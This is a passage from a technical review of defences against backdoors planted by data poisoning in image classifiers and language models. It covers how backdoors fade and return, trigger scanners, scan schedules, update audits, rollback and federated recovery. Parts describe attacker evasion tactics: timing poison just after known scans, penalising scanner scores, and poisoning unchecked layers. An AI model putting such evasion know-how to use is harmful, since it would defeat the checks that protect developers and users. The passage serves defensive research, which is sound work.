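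These experiments tested deliberate repairs, which may leave different traces from ordinary clean updates. The closest evidence on ordinary training comes from Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack, in which the first dose of poison seemed to help the second. But the attack didn't test relearning, because the second dose came before the effect of the first had time to fade.

Some attackers may want a backdoor to be inactive at first. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes one that has no visible effect when the model is deployed, even if the trigger is present, and becomes active later without further action by the attacker.

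### Evidence that removal is possible

A backdoor doesn't always return. Min and colleagues also repaired models by training them on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and only 2.2% after they tried to bring the backdoor back. When they mixed the weights of the repaired and backdoored models, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model.

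A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Min and colleagues developed a method that works with an approximate reconstruction of it. During the repair, it repeatedly corrects a version of the model whose weights are closer to the backdoored model's, which pushes the final weights farther from them. After the same attempt at reactivation, the average ASR was between 3.7% and 5.0% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, far below the ASRs after other repairs. Min and colleagues state in the paper's text that it was less than 4.5% on all three datasets, which doesn't match these figures. The method lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

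*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examines whether removing a known backdoor from a language model also removes unknown ones. It covers six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a different sequence of three unusual words, and the effects included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, taking a positive or negative tone, and producing a fixed sentence.

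They then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 training steps of 1,024 samples each. In 1% of the samples, ordinary text followed the trigger, so each removal run contained about 205 examples of it. As a control, they trained the models for 20 steps on clean text alone, which left all the ASRs unchanged. The other backdoors therefore didn't weaken just because training continued. But 20 steps cover only about 84 million tokens, far too few to show how the backdoors would fade in the long run.

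In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence left the French backdoor almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors were also the hardest to remove indirectly. Their attack success rate stayed near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. If this pattern holds more widely, indirect removal would be least reliable against attackers who want one exact output, such as a particular command.

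Bouger and colleagues also studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted two language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Removing either one removed the other. Bouger and colleagues had added a third backdoor, for lower-case text, much later, and removing it weakened both language-switching backdoors. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken others planted at a different stage of training, which matters because a defender may not know when an attacker planted a backdoor.

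To explain which removals carry over, the researchers measured how each one changed the model's internal activations. A backdoor's ASR stayed high until these changes came close to those produced by removing that backdoor directly, then fell sharply. This looks like another case of strength declining before the ASR does, so a run that stops just after the sharp fall might leave much of the backdoor in place.

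A simpler explanation for some of the carry-over is that the models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three strange words in the middle of a text, since all the triggers had this form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this and note that triggers with a different length, form or position may behave differently. They suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoors too. So far, the evidence supports this only for triggers that resemble the planted ones.

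### Relearning compared with a model that was never poisoned

Researchers can tell a removed backdoor from a hidden one by measuring how much new poison each model needs before the trigger works. In this invented example, the trigger must again overcome an average lead of five points, with a standard deviation of one, and each poisoned batch adds one point of strength.

| New poisoned batches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
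|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with 3 points of old strength left | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ASR with 1 point left | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| ASR of a never-poisoned model | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 99.9% |

Before any new poison is added, the models' attack success rates are almost the same. After three poisoned batches, they are 84%, 16% and 2%. After eight, they are almost the same again, because that much poison backdoors any of the models. A test that uses only one amount of poison can therefore miss the difference if that amount is too small or too large.

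Min and colleagues included a never-poisoned model but tested only one small amount of poison. Their test therefore shows that the old backdoors returned more easily than new ones formed, but not how many times less poison the old ones needed. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) varies the amount. A model that answers questions about images was repaired by several different methods, and each repaired version was then trained on 10 to 500 new poisoned samples. After two older repairs, 50 samples were enough to restore a high ASR. After the paper's own repair, the ASR rose much more slowly.

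The paper concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild this backdoor from scratch. But it compares the repaired models only with an unrepaired one, not with a model that was never poisoned. If a never-poisoned model needed even more samples to learn the backdoor than the repaired models did, some of the old backdoor would have survived the new repair too. A complete test would combine the two designs by using several doses of poison and including a never-poisoned model at each dose.

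The never-poisoned model should also go through the same clean updates as the faded model. Souly and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can make a backdoor harder to learn, so a control without those updates might learn the backdoor too easily and hide a real difference. It would also be useful to train the faded model on an unrelated trigger. If it learned that trigger as quickly as the old one, the model would be easy to backdoor in general, and fast relearning would be little evidence that the old backdoor had survived.

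A repaired model might also learn the backdoor more slowly than one that was never poisoned, if the repair taught it to ignore the trigger, as training with correct labels does. The model would then be better protected than a clean one, but that protection could fade under later updates, just as a backdoor can.

Anyone running this test needs the trigger. Researchers have it, and so do developers who plant harmless backdoors in their own models, as Zhang and colleagues propose. They could repeat the test on copies of successive checkpoints to measure how much of a backdoor remains long after its ASR has reached zero.

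## Detecting a backdoor whose strength changes over time

A defender looking for an attacker's backdoor usually has to find the trigger first, and this gets harder as the backdoor fades.

### How scanners reconstruct a trigger

Neural Cleanse (2019) and TABOR (2020) scan image classifiers and try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, such as "bird", they search for the smallest change that makes the model give almost every picture that label. A small square is enough in a model with the yellow-square backdoor, while an ordinary model needs a fairly large change.

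Neural Cleanse describes the change by a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A picture x then becomes (1 − m)·x + m·p. The scanner looks for the p and m that minimise

average loss for the label "bird" + λ·|m|

Here |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the scanner favors a small mask. The scanner adjusts λ so that the change still works on at least 99% of pictures. TABOR adds further penalties, such as one for scattered patterns.

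The scanner then checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others. Suppose the changes for nine classes cover 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 67, 70 and 75 pixels, and the change for "bird" covers only 14. The median of all ten is 61 pixels, and the median distance from it is 6. The anomaly index for "bird" is its distance from the median, 47, divided by 1.48 × 6, which gives 5.3. An index above 2 raises an alarm.

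Suppose clean updates weaken the backdoor until the yellow square works on only 60% of pictures. The scanner still requires a change that works on 99%, so it has to find one larger than the square. If that change covers 45 pixels, the index falls to 1.8 and the scanner raises no alarm, although an attacker using the square would still succeed more than half the time.

### A test on updated models

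Li and colleagues ran both scanners on their CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the patch, overlay and warping triggers described earlier. They scanned the initial models at four required ASRs and scanned the backdoored ones again after one clean update. The table gives the average anomaly index over five models.

| Required ASR | Scanner | Clean model | Patch | Overlay | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
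| 99% | Neural Cleanse | 1.52 | 3.13 | 3.35 | 2.44 |
| 99% | TABOR | 1.84 | 2.12 | 3.11 | 2.01 |
| 99%, after one clean update | Neural Cleanse | – | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.87 |
| 99%, after one clean update | TABOR | – | 1.54 | 2.12 | 1.45 |
| 75% | Neural Cleanse | 1.26 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 1.64 |
| 75% | TABOR | 1.90 | 2.89 | 2.46 | 1.86 |
| 50% | Neural Cleanse | 2.27 | 3.23 | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| 50% | TABOR | 1.34 | 2.06 | 3.02 | 1.52 |
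| 25% | Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 25% | TABOR | 3.31 | 2.41 | 2.01 | 1.51 |

Before any update, the average index was above 2 for every backdoor, though TABOR only barely detected the patch and the warp. After one clean update, the average index was below 2 in five of the six cases. In the 2022 version of these experiments, the default patch backdoor kept an ASR above 50% for almost five updates on average. The settings differed, but a scanner can evidently stop detecting a backdoor long before the backdoor stops working.

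Requiring a lower ASR caused false alarms. Clean models scored an average of 2.27 with Neural Cleanse at 50% and 3.31 with TABOR at 25%, where they scored higher than all three kinds of backdoored model. One likely reason is that some classes in every classifier are easier to reach than others. Changing a few pixels may push half of all pictures into the easiest class, so that class stands out even without a backdoor.

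Li and colleagues conclude that lowering the required ASR doesn't work, but their results at 75% are more encouraging. Both scanners detected the patch and the overlay and missed only the warp, and neither scanner's average score for clean models was above 2. But they tried the lower requirements only on models that hadn't yet been updated, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 75% requirement would catch a faded backdoor. The averages also come from only five models each, and TABOR's score for clean models went from 1.90 to 1.34 to 3.31 as the requirement fell, which looks more like noise than a trend.

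### How often to scan

A scan also has to happen while the backdoor is detectable. Let W be the number of successive checkpoints on which the scanner would find the backdoor, and suppose it runs every k updates. If the backdoor appears at a random point between two scans, W of the k possible positions put a scan inside this window. The chance of a scan in time is therefore

min(1, W/k)

The hypothetical backdoor from the lifespan example had an ASR of 99% right after poisoning and 21% ten clean updates later. A scanner that works down to an ASR of 20% could find it on 11 checkpoints, counting the one right after poisoning. If scans run every 50 updates, the chance that one falls in this window is 11/50, or 22%. The window shrinks to seven checkpoints (a 14% chance) for a scanner that needs an ASR of 50%, and to three (6%) for one that needs 90%. The chance of detection is lower still if the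 scanner sometimes misses backdoors inside the window. With a miss rate of one in ten, 22% becomes about 20%.

At Composer's fastest pace of one new version every five hours, 11 checkpoints cover 55 hours. A daily scan would always fall inside that window, a weekly scan about a third of the time, and a quarterly scan about 2.5% of the time.

The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. An attacker who does can start poisoning just after a scan and will escape detection every time if the backdoor fades before the next one. The defender can prevent this by choosing which checkpoints to scan at random. If each checkpoint has a 1 in 50 chance of being scanned, the chance of at least one scan in the 11-checkpoint window is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, even if the attacker knows this probability.

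More frequent scans also produce more false alarms. At Composer's fastest pace, a scanner that checked every version and had a 1% false-alarm rate would raise more than four false alarms a quarter. These would probably cluster, because successive versions share most of their weights and so would share whatever harmless peculiarity caused the first alarm.

All this applies to products that serve every new version to users. A developer who releases a model every few months can scan each version before release, and a backdoor that rises and fades between two releases never reaches users at full strength. A released version could still contain a backdoor that is too weak for the scanner to detect but strong enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, or one that later returns through reactivation. Developers who serve every version could also scan each one first, but this delays every deployment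 by the length of a scan, so only fast scanners suit a five-hour cycle.

### Why early scans can find more

The trigger may be easier to find soon after poisoning, when similar phrases may also activate the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia run, such phrases briefly made the model switch to German. They had almost stopped doing so long before the attack success rate of the exact trigger fell.

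A scanner can find a backdoor without guessing the exact trigger, because similar phrases sometimes activate it too. Suppose a scanner tries 50 such phrases, each with a 5% chance of activating the backdoor. The probability that at least one succeeds is 92%. If clean training cuts the chance per phrase to 0.1%, that probability falls to 5%, even if the exact trigger still works every time. Scanners that improve a guess step by step face the same problem, because they need a partly correct guess to work better than a wrong one. Souly and colleagues point out that this effect of clean training gives attackers a reason to poison early in a training run.

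A realistic attack may be harder to detect. Souly and colleagues saw near-trigger accuracy dip when every sample in the batch was poisoned, but not in the Pythia runs that mixed poisoned and clean samples in each batch. It also stayed high when they fine-tuned Llama on randomly mixed data. An attacker who can only scatter a few poisoned samples among clean ones might therefore plant a precise backdoor from the start.

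Other backdoors are much less precise. In tests described in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), trigger words that weren't used to plant the backdoors also made the models give harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The tests don't show whether clean updates would have made the backdoors more precise.

### Scanners for language models

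A scanner for language models has to search through words instead of adjusting pixels, and a model's vocabulary often contains tens of thousands of tokens. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, narrows the search by sampling text from the suspect model, which may reproduce parts of the trigger if it has memorised poisoned samples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

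Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A developer who scans hundreds of versions could use a scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, but not one with a 20% rate.

Sampling can also produce very few clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 short samples from a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter was related to the backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive tone rather than a fixed phrase, which may make this an unusually hard case. At a rate of one in 512, a scan would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of at least one clue. Models gradually forget memorised text, so clean updates would probably make clues rarer still. If the rate fell by three quarters, the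 scan would need about 6,100 samples.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect with a trusted reference, a clean fine-tune of the same base model. Subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect's gives a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. For each token t, the method takes x(t), the input that t produces at a given layer of the base model, and averages the size of ΔW·x(t) over the matrices that read this input. The average is large if the layer responds to t very differently in the suspect and the reference.

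Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the response to some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, these scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares a handful of clean fine-tunes with one another to find the normal range for each token:

z(t) = (score of t in the suspect − its average between clean models) / its standard deviation between clean models

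For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the candidate token with the highest z was part of the real trigger. An auditor must still guess the rest of the phrase and test it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, preparing the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the result for every later suspect model. This could make the method practical for frequent scans, if it works on larger models. Khilar cites research on another weight-based method, which separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance in one with 7 billion.

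An attacker who controls training can evade Khilar's scanner by penalising high scores for the trigger. In a test with two backdoor designs, this cut the number of triggers found from two to none, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. An outside contractor who trains the model could add such a penalty, but someone who can only supply poisoned samples can't.

None of these language-model results involves a backdoor that clean updates had weakened. In the closest test, Khilar placed backdoors in the later layers of four GPT-2 models, then retrained the early layers on clean data for up to eight passes. The scanner still found every trigger, but the average ASR also remained at 98% or higher. The test therefore shows that a strong backdoor can remain detectable after some clean training, but not whether a weakened one would.

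The weight changes that reveal the trigger to the scanner might disappear while the backdoor still works, or remain after its ASR has fallen. When Khilar reset all the weights that the scanner reads to their original values, the ASR was still 97%, so the backdoor did not need those changes to work.

### What a defender can watch

A defender can scan a finished checkpoint, compare checkpoints, inspect individual updates, check incoming data or monitor the model in use. These methods give signals at different times, and ordinary changes in the data affect each of them differently.

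| What to watch | When it gives a signal | How ordinary change causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | While the backdoor is strong enough for the scanner, usually around its peak | Some classes or words become easier to reach for harmless reasons |
| Difference between checkpoints | If poison arrived between them | New subject matter also changes the weights in unusual ways |
| One update | If that update contains poison | Participants with unusual data send unusual updates |
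| Incoming data | While poisoned samples arrive, before the ASR rises | New names and phrases look like rare triggers |
| Use of the model | When someone enters the trigger | Users' requests change |

A defender who compares checkpoints has to decide how far apart they should be. Suppose each update moves the weights a distance u in a random direction, and each poisoned update also moves them one unit in the backdoor's direction. After m poisoned updates, the backdoor change is m and the ordinary change is about u√m, so their ratio is √m/u. If the poison is spread over ten updates, the backdoor is therefore about three times easier to see by comparing the checkpoints before and after all ten than by comparing those before and after any one.

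Once poisoning stops, waiting makes the comparison harder. If 25 clean updates follow a single poisoned one, the ordinary change is about five times as large as it was after the first update. If the backdoor fades by 2% per update, it has 60% of its strength left, so the ratio of backdoor strength to ordinary change has dropped to about 12% of its original value. If the weights kept drifting in the same direction, the ratio would be even lower.

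The earlier checkpoint must also be free of the backdoor. If the third update introduced the poison, comparing versions 9 and 10 shows only the effect of a clean update. Comparing against a fixed, trusted reference model avoids this problem, but the comparison then includes every ordinary change since that reference. Clean fine-tunes can show which changes are normal only if their training resembles the model's own. In one of Khilar's tests, a mismatch in training settings caused false alarms on two of six clean models. Rescaling each model's changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the scanner still detected every backdoor.

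In federated learning, a malicious update is easier to detect on its own than after averaging, which dilutes it. If the server averages 100 updates of similar size, a single malicious one makes up about 1% of the result. In their paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording who submitted each update and flagging updates that change the weights unusually strongly or in an unusually small area. Secure aggregation prevents this for individual participants. Attackers can also easily fake the size of their changes. Khilar tried several scanning rules that relied on the size of the suspect's weight changes, and low-effort attacks defeated all of them, for example by filling untouched layers with noise of a normal size. An audit that recomputes the update doesn't depend on its size.

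Checking the incoming data is the only one of these methods that can give a warning before the backdoor exists. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for rare patterns, near-duplicates from a few sources, and bursts of ratings at regular intervals, but they don't measure how well these checks work. After the poisoned samples have passed, new data contain no evidence of them, even if the backdoor is still strong.

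Even an accurate filter can let through enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of them, so an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to supply 250,000. They calculate that this is only 0.00029% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. But the filter would also remove almost 250,000 documents, which should alert the developer even though the backdoor forms. A developer who deletes the documents without counting them would miss this warning. The attack is also much harder in a small update, since a dataset of 50,000 documents is too small to contain 250,000 poisoned ones.

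Monitoring the model in use gives no signal until somebody enters the trigger. If the monitor checks only the model's answers, the attack must also succeed, so a backdoor with an attack success rate of 20% is visible in about one attempt in five. A monitor that checks the model's internal activity might also notice failed attempts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that certain internal features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. These features didn't necessarily control the model's response, so they might still reveal a trigger after its effect had faded, but the paper reports no test of this.

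*Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites probes, simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, that detected when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained on examples that didn't include the trigger. But a monitor for a popular product needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Jain gave a figure of 400 million requests a day for Cursor's Tab model. At that volume, a rate of 0.01% would mean 40,000 false alarms a day, while an attacker might use the trigger only a few times.

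### Dating the injection

Once a defender finds a trigger, they can use stored checkpoints to find out when the backdoor appeared. They add the trigger to the same set of inputs for each checkpoint and measure the attack success rate (ASR). For example, a developer who discovers a trigger in version 60 could test every tenth version.

| Version | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
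| ASR (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 71 | 33 | 9 |

The backdoor first became effective between versions 20 and 30. The developer can now test version 25 and keep halving the remaining range, which takes at most four more tests. Starting by halving the whole range from 0 to 60 would be risky, because a version can have a low ASR either because it predates the injection or because the backdoor has faded.

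Knowing the trigger also makes it possible to detect much weaker backdoors. If the ASR is 2%, 100 triggered inputs have a 13% chance of producing no successes, but 500 will almost certainly produce at least one. In the toy model of fading with 2% lost per update, the ASR drops below 90% after about 23 clean updates but is still 2% after 60. A trigger found on one checkpoint can therefore reveal the backdoor in many others where a scanner would have missed it.

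The developer needs to run the same test on a version from before any suspected poisoning. If the trigger works there too, it may exploit an ordinary weakness of the model, as the optimised triggers did in the federated experiments by Dao and colleagues. A reconstructed trigger can also mislead by failing on an earlier checkpoint where the attacker's exact trigger works, because it fits the checkpoint on which the scanner found it.

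A backdoor can gain strength before its ASR rises, so the developer should also check data from before the rise. Measuring how much more likely the attacker's output is after the trigger than after a similar harmless phrase could reveal this early growth.

The delay was much longer in the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, where the attack success rate (ASR) of the file-path backdoor rose sharply only during clean supervised fine-tuning. An investigator who dated the backdoor by this rise would wrongly blame the clean fine-tuning data. But with 32 attempts per prompt, the attack already succeeded on 30% of prompts after pretraining, so an investigator who made repeated attempts could have traced the backdoor to that stage.

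Dating a backdoor also depends on what the developer has stored. Banerjee and Aarne recommend cryptographically signed records of checkpoints, with their data sources, training settings and test results. They warn that keeping the weights, gradients and data for every training step would probably create major storage bottlenecks. Keeping only the weights of each served version takes much less space. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three months of versions at Composer's fastest pace would need about 6 terabytes. The same number of versions of a trillion-parameter model would need almost 900 terabytes.

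Storing only every tenth version cuts the storage needed to a tenth, but widens the range of possible dates to ten updates. A backdoor detectable on fewer than ten successive versions could also fall entirely between two stored versions. The formula for scan intervals also applies here, with k as the gap between stored versions and W as the number of versions on which the known trigger has a measurable effect.

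Signatures let the developer confirm that a stored checkpoint is the version users received. They can't confirm that its training was free of tampering, because the weights change constantly during training, leaving no stable reference to check them against. How quickly the attack success rate rises can help narrow down the cause. If it jumps from zero to 99% in one version, the attacker may have replaced a checkpoint or put a lot of poisoned data into a single update. A climb over many versions suggests that poisoned data kept arriving, so the developer should look for a source that contributed to all of them.

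## Auditing updates, speeding up forgetting and rolling back

An update audit can stop a poisoned update before it enters the model, whereas a scanner can find a backdoor only after the model has learned it. But recomputing every update would cancel much of what the owner saves by using outside trainers, so Seddik and colleagues tested how well an owner does by auditing only a few updates.

### Auditing one step in ten

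One experiment used 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious, to train a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10. The model's owner picked one trainer for each step and audited 10% of the steps. When an audited update was malicious, the audit caught it 90% of the time. The owner then rejected the update and cut that trainer's selection weight by 20%, making the trainer less likely to be picked again.

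The attack success rate was 99.5% when clean updates from the honest half were the only protection, and 7.2% with audits. Clean accuracy was 80% in both cases. The audits added 2.8% to the running time, about what one would expect from checking one step in ten when each check takes 30% as long as a training step.

The penalty contributes more to the drop than rejecting the caught updates does, because a trainer caught once is less likely to get any later step. After ten catches, its weight is down to 11%. The audits catch only 9% of malicious updates, so rejection alone lowers the malicious share of steps from 50% to 45.5%. That can't explain the drop, since in the Markov chain described earlier, this backdoor is live at least 99% of the time even with a malicious share of 20%.

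Even so, the published settings look too mild for such a large drop. In a run of 10,000 steps, the owner would audit about 1,000 and catch at most about 450 malicious updates, or nine per malicious trainer. Nine catches would cut a trainer's weight to 13%, and the malicious group would still train 12% of all steps. Its actual share would be a little over 20%, because the owner picks penalised trainers less often and so catches fewer of their updates. At that share, the chain predicts that the backdoor would be live nearly all the time.

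In the paper, the penalty applies only to the trainer who was caught. If each catch instead cut the weight of all 50 malicious trainers, their share would fall below 1%, which would fit the result much better, so the simulation may have differed from its description.

A harsher penalty would work faster. If the owner excluded trainers the first time they were caught, only about one of the 50 malicious trainers would remain after 2,700 steps. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the owner would also exclude about two honest trainers.

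Any such penalty depends on trainers keeping the same identity. A trainer who can rejoin under a new name regains full weight, and an attacker can register many names at once. This is a minor problem for a developer with ten contractors, but a serious one for a product that learns from anonymous users. The experiment also used only one small model, and it simulated the auditor as a random draw with a fixed success rate instead of running a real check.

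### What a real audit recomputes

The simulated auditor imitates the method in *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025). The trainer submits the new weights with a recipe: the exact batch in its original order, the training settings, the random seeds and, where necessary, the software and hardware. The auditor loads the previous checkpoint, freezes the early layers and repeats the training step for the last ones. Repeated honest runs show how much distance between the result and the submitted weights is normal, and the auditor rejects the update if they are too far apart.

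Seddik and colleagues tested this on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned part of the batch. In three of the models, recomputing only the output layer revealed a clear difference when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In the fourth, the difference appeared only at 50%, but checking a few more layers revealed smaller amounts of poisoning. The paper reports distances between weights instead of a detection rate, so the basis for the 90% used in the later simulation is unclear.

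An attacker who knows which layers the auditor checks could submit honest values for those and poison the others. The experiments don't include this attack. The auditor could make it riskier for the attacker by choosing the layers at random after the trainer has submitted the update.

More fundamentally, the audit only checks whether the trainer used the declared data. If the declared batch contains poisoned samples, the recomputed step still matches and the update passes. Audits therefore protect against dishonest trainers, but detecting poison that arrives through users' text or ratings requires a separate check of the data.

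The method also requires the trainer and auditor to use identical hardware, and it works poorly with LoRA adapters because they leave the output layer unchanged. It becomes less reliable when the auditor checks several steps at once, since small errors from the frozen layers build up.

### A learning rate that rises and falls

Besides auditing updates to keep poison out, an owner can make the model forget it faster. Li and colleagues normally updated their image classifiers at a constant learning rate of 0.01. Raising the rate to 0.5 cut every backdoor's lifespan to zero, but after 15 updates clean accuracy had fallen from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

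The next experiment used slanted triangular learning rates, a schedule in which the rate climbs from zero to 0.5 and then falls back to zero during each update. Most backdoor lifespans were again zero, and accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. The large steps probably move the weights far from those of the backdoored model, and the small steps at the end let them converge to a good solution for the clean data.

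In the two-weight model, fading depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This schedule's learning rate averages 0.25, which is 25 times the usual rate. At that rate, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 26% per update instead of 1.2%. That is still too little to remove a strong backdoor in one update, so interference from the clean data probably caused most of the fading here too.

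A lifespan of zero means only that the ASR was no longer above 50% after one clean update, and the experiments didn't test reactivation. The schedule also can't be expected to help while the attacker is still poisoning updates. Li and colleagues confirmed that a backdoor persists if the attacker poisons enough of every update, and a high learning rate helps the model learn new poison as well as forget old poison. When the attacker poisoned two or five updates and then stopped, the schedule still cut the lifespan to zero.

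The peak learning rate was 50 times the usual one, and the drawbacks of such an increase for a language model are unknown. Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned their language models at a learning rate of 0.00005, so the same increase would raise it to 0.0025, although learning rates for different training algorithms aren't directly comparable.

Large steps would probably damage a language model more than they damaged the image classifiers. Every update in the image experiments contained fresh pictures of all ten classes, so the classifier could relearn whatever it had lost. An update to a language model usually covers a small part of what the model knows, so it wouldn't restore damaged skills outside that part. Marek and colleagues found that higher learning rates made models forget more English while learning Spanish. A developer could mix in a broad sample of older data, but would have to pay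 for the extra training and make sure the sample was clean.

Developers could measure this trade-off on a copy of their own model by planting a harmless backdoor, raising the peak rate in stages, and recording the ASR and ordinary test scores at each stage.

### Clean training before release

A waiting period is a stretch of training on trusted data between the last use of outside data and the model's release. It most clearly helps against last-minute poisoning, because attackers can't add data to the final training steps even if they know the release date.

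In the toy model, a backdoor loses 2% of its strength per update, gains one point per poisoned update and is live above a threshold of 4. A burst of five poisoned updates leaves a strength of 4.8. Ten clean updates reduce this to 3.9, so a model released after them has no live backdoor. If the attack had left a strength of 10, the developer would have to wait for 46 clean updates before releasing the model.

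A developer who doesn't know about the attack can't tell which of these applies, and backdoors faded at such different speeds in experiments that the results don't give a general figure.

A waiting period long enough to stop a single burst of poisoning fails when the poisoning is continuous. Suppose each release follows five poisoned updates on outside data and then ten clean updates, with each cycle starting from the previous release.

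| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength at release | 3.9 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 15 |

The first release is just below the threshold, but the second is well above it because the new poison adds to what was left of the old. To keep every release below 4, the developer would need 37 clean updates for every five on outside data. Few developers would accept this, since they update the model so that it learns from outside data.

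The waiting data must also be clean. At a strength of 4, a clean update removes only 0.08 points, so one poisoned update in every 12 is enough to cancel the fading. More data from the same users or websites would therefore extend the exposure instead of ending it. Holding new data back for a few weeks before training on them doesn't weaken any backdoor, but it gives the developer time to discover a bad source.

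Developers who use a waiting period should scan the model before the period starts, because a single clean update hid most backdoors from the scanners that Li and colleagues tested.

### Rolling back step by step

Rolling back means restoring a checkpoint from before the attack and training forward from there without the poison. Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in version 60 and determines that its ASR rose between versions 20 and 30.

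1. The developer looks for the last clean checkpoint. Version 20 has an ASR of zero, but the backdoor may already have been gaining strength. If the suspect source first contributed data to version 14, version 13 is the safer choice.
2. The developer removes the suspect data from all later updates and from any store of old examples. Any poisoned samples left in either place could teach the model the backdoor again.
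3. The developer trains version 13 on the remaining data from the 47 later updates. Meanwhile, users can have version 13 itself, which is out of date but free of this backdoor.
4. The developer tests the new model with the trigger, and ideally also checks whether it relearns the backdoor faster than a model that was never poisoned.

At Composer's fastest pace, 47 updates cover almost ten days of data. Replay is also less exact for a model that learns from feedback, because users rated answers from the versions the developer discarded, and the restored model might have answered differently.

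### Tracing poison to its source

The second step requires the developer to know which data to remove. If the trigger is a known, fixed phrase, a text search may be enough. Otherwise, the developer can try to trace the poisoned data from an input that the backdoor made the model misclassify. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes two methods for centrally trained models. One repeatedly clusters and prunes the training examples to isolate the poisoned ones, and the other estimates how much each example influenced the wrong answer. Both work less well when the training data are unbalanced.

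The earlier formula for interference gives a simple version of such an estimate. If F is the "bird" score of the misclassified picture and g is the gradient of the loss on one training example, a step on that example changes the score by about −η∇F·g. The developer can calculate this at several stored checkpoints and inspect the examples that raised the score most. Ordinary bird pictures also raise it, so a high value doesn't prove that an example is poisoned.

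In federated learning, the server has no training examples to inspect. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes that the server store the shared model and the participants' updates from some training rounds, then use them to trace one misclassified input back to the malicious participants. *UTrace* (2024) covers the related problem of tracing poison when several parties train a model together on private data. Both methods can begin only after someone notices a suspicious output, but users other than the attacker rarely enter the trigger that produces one.

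### Recovering a federated model

Even after a server has identified the malicious participants, it may not know when their attack began. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, therefore went back to the initial model and repeated the training without them. To spare the remaining participants most of the work, the server estimates their updates from stored ones:

estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − old model)

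Here both models come from the same round, and H approximates how a participant's update changes when the weights change. Participants compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate is abnormally large.

In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 participants were malicious and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%. Recovery and full retraining both reduced it to 1%, but recovery required 88% less work from participants. This is consistent with the recovery schedule, in which participants compute real updates in about 222 of 2,000 rounds. When Cao and colleagues reused the stored updates without correcting them, the resulting models were little better than random guessing. A developer who tried to roll back by adding old weight changes to a clean checkpoint would probably have the same problem.

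The server must store every participant's updates, which took at most 200 gigabytes in these tests. Cao and colleagues estimate that storing the updates of a million participants who each take part in 100 rounds would take 100 terabytes with a small image network. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the same number of updates would take about 1.4 million terabytes. Stored updates could also expose participants' private data if someone later broke into the server. Secure aggregation prevents the server from collecting individual participants' updates.

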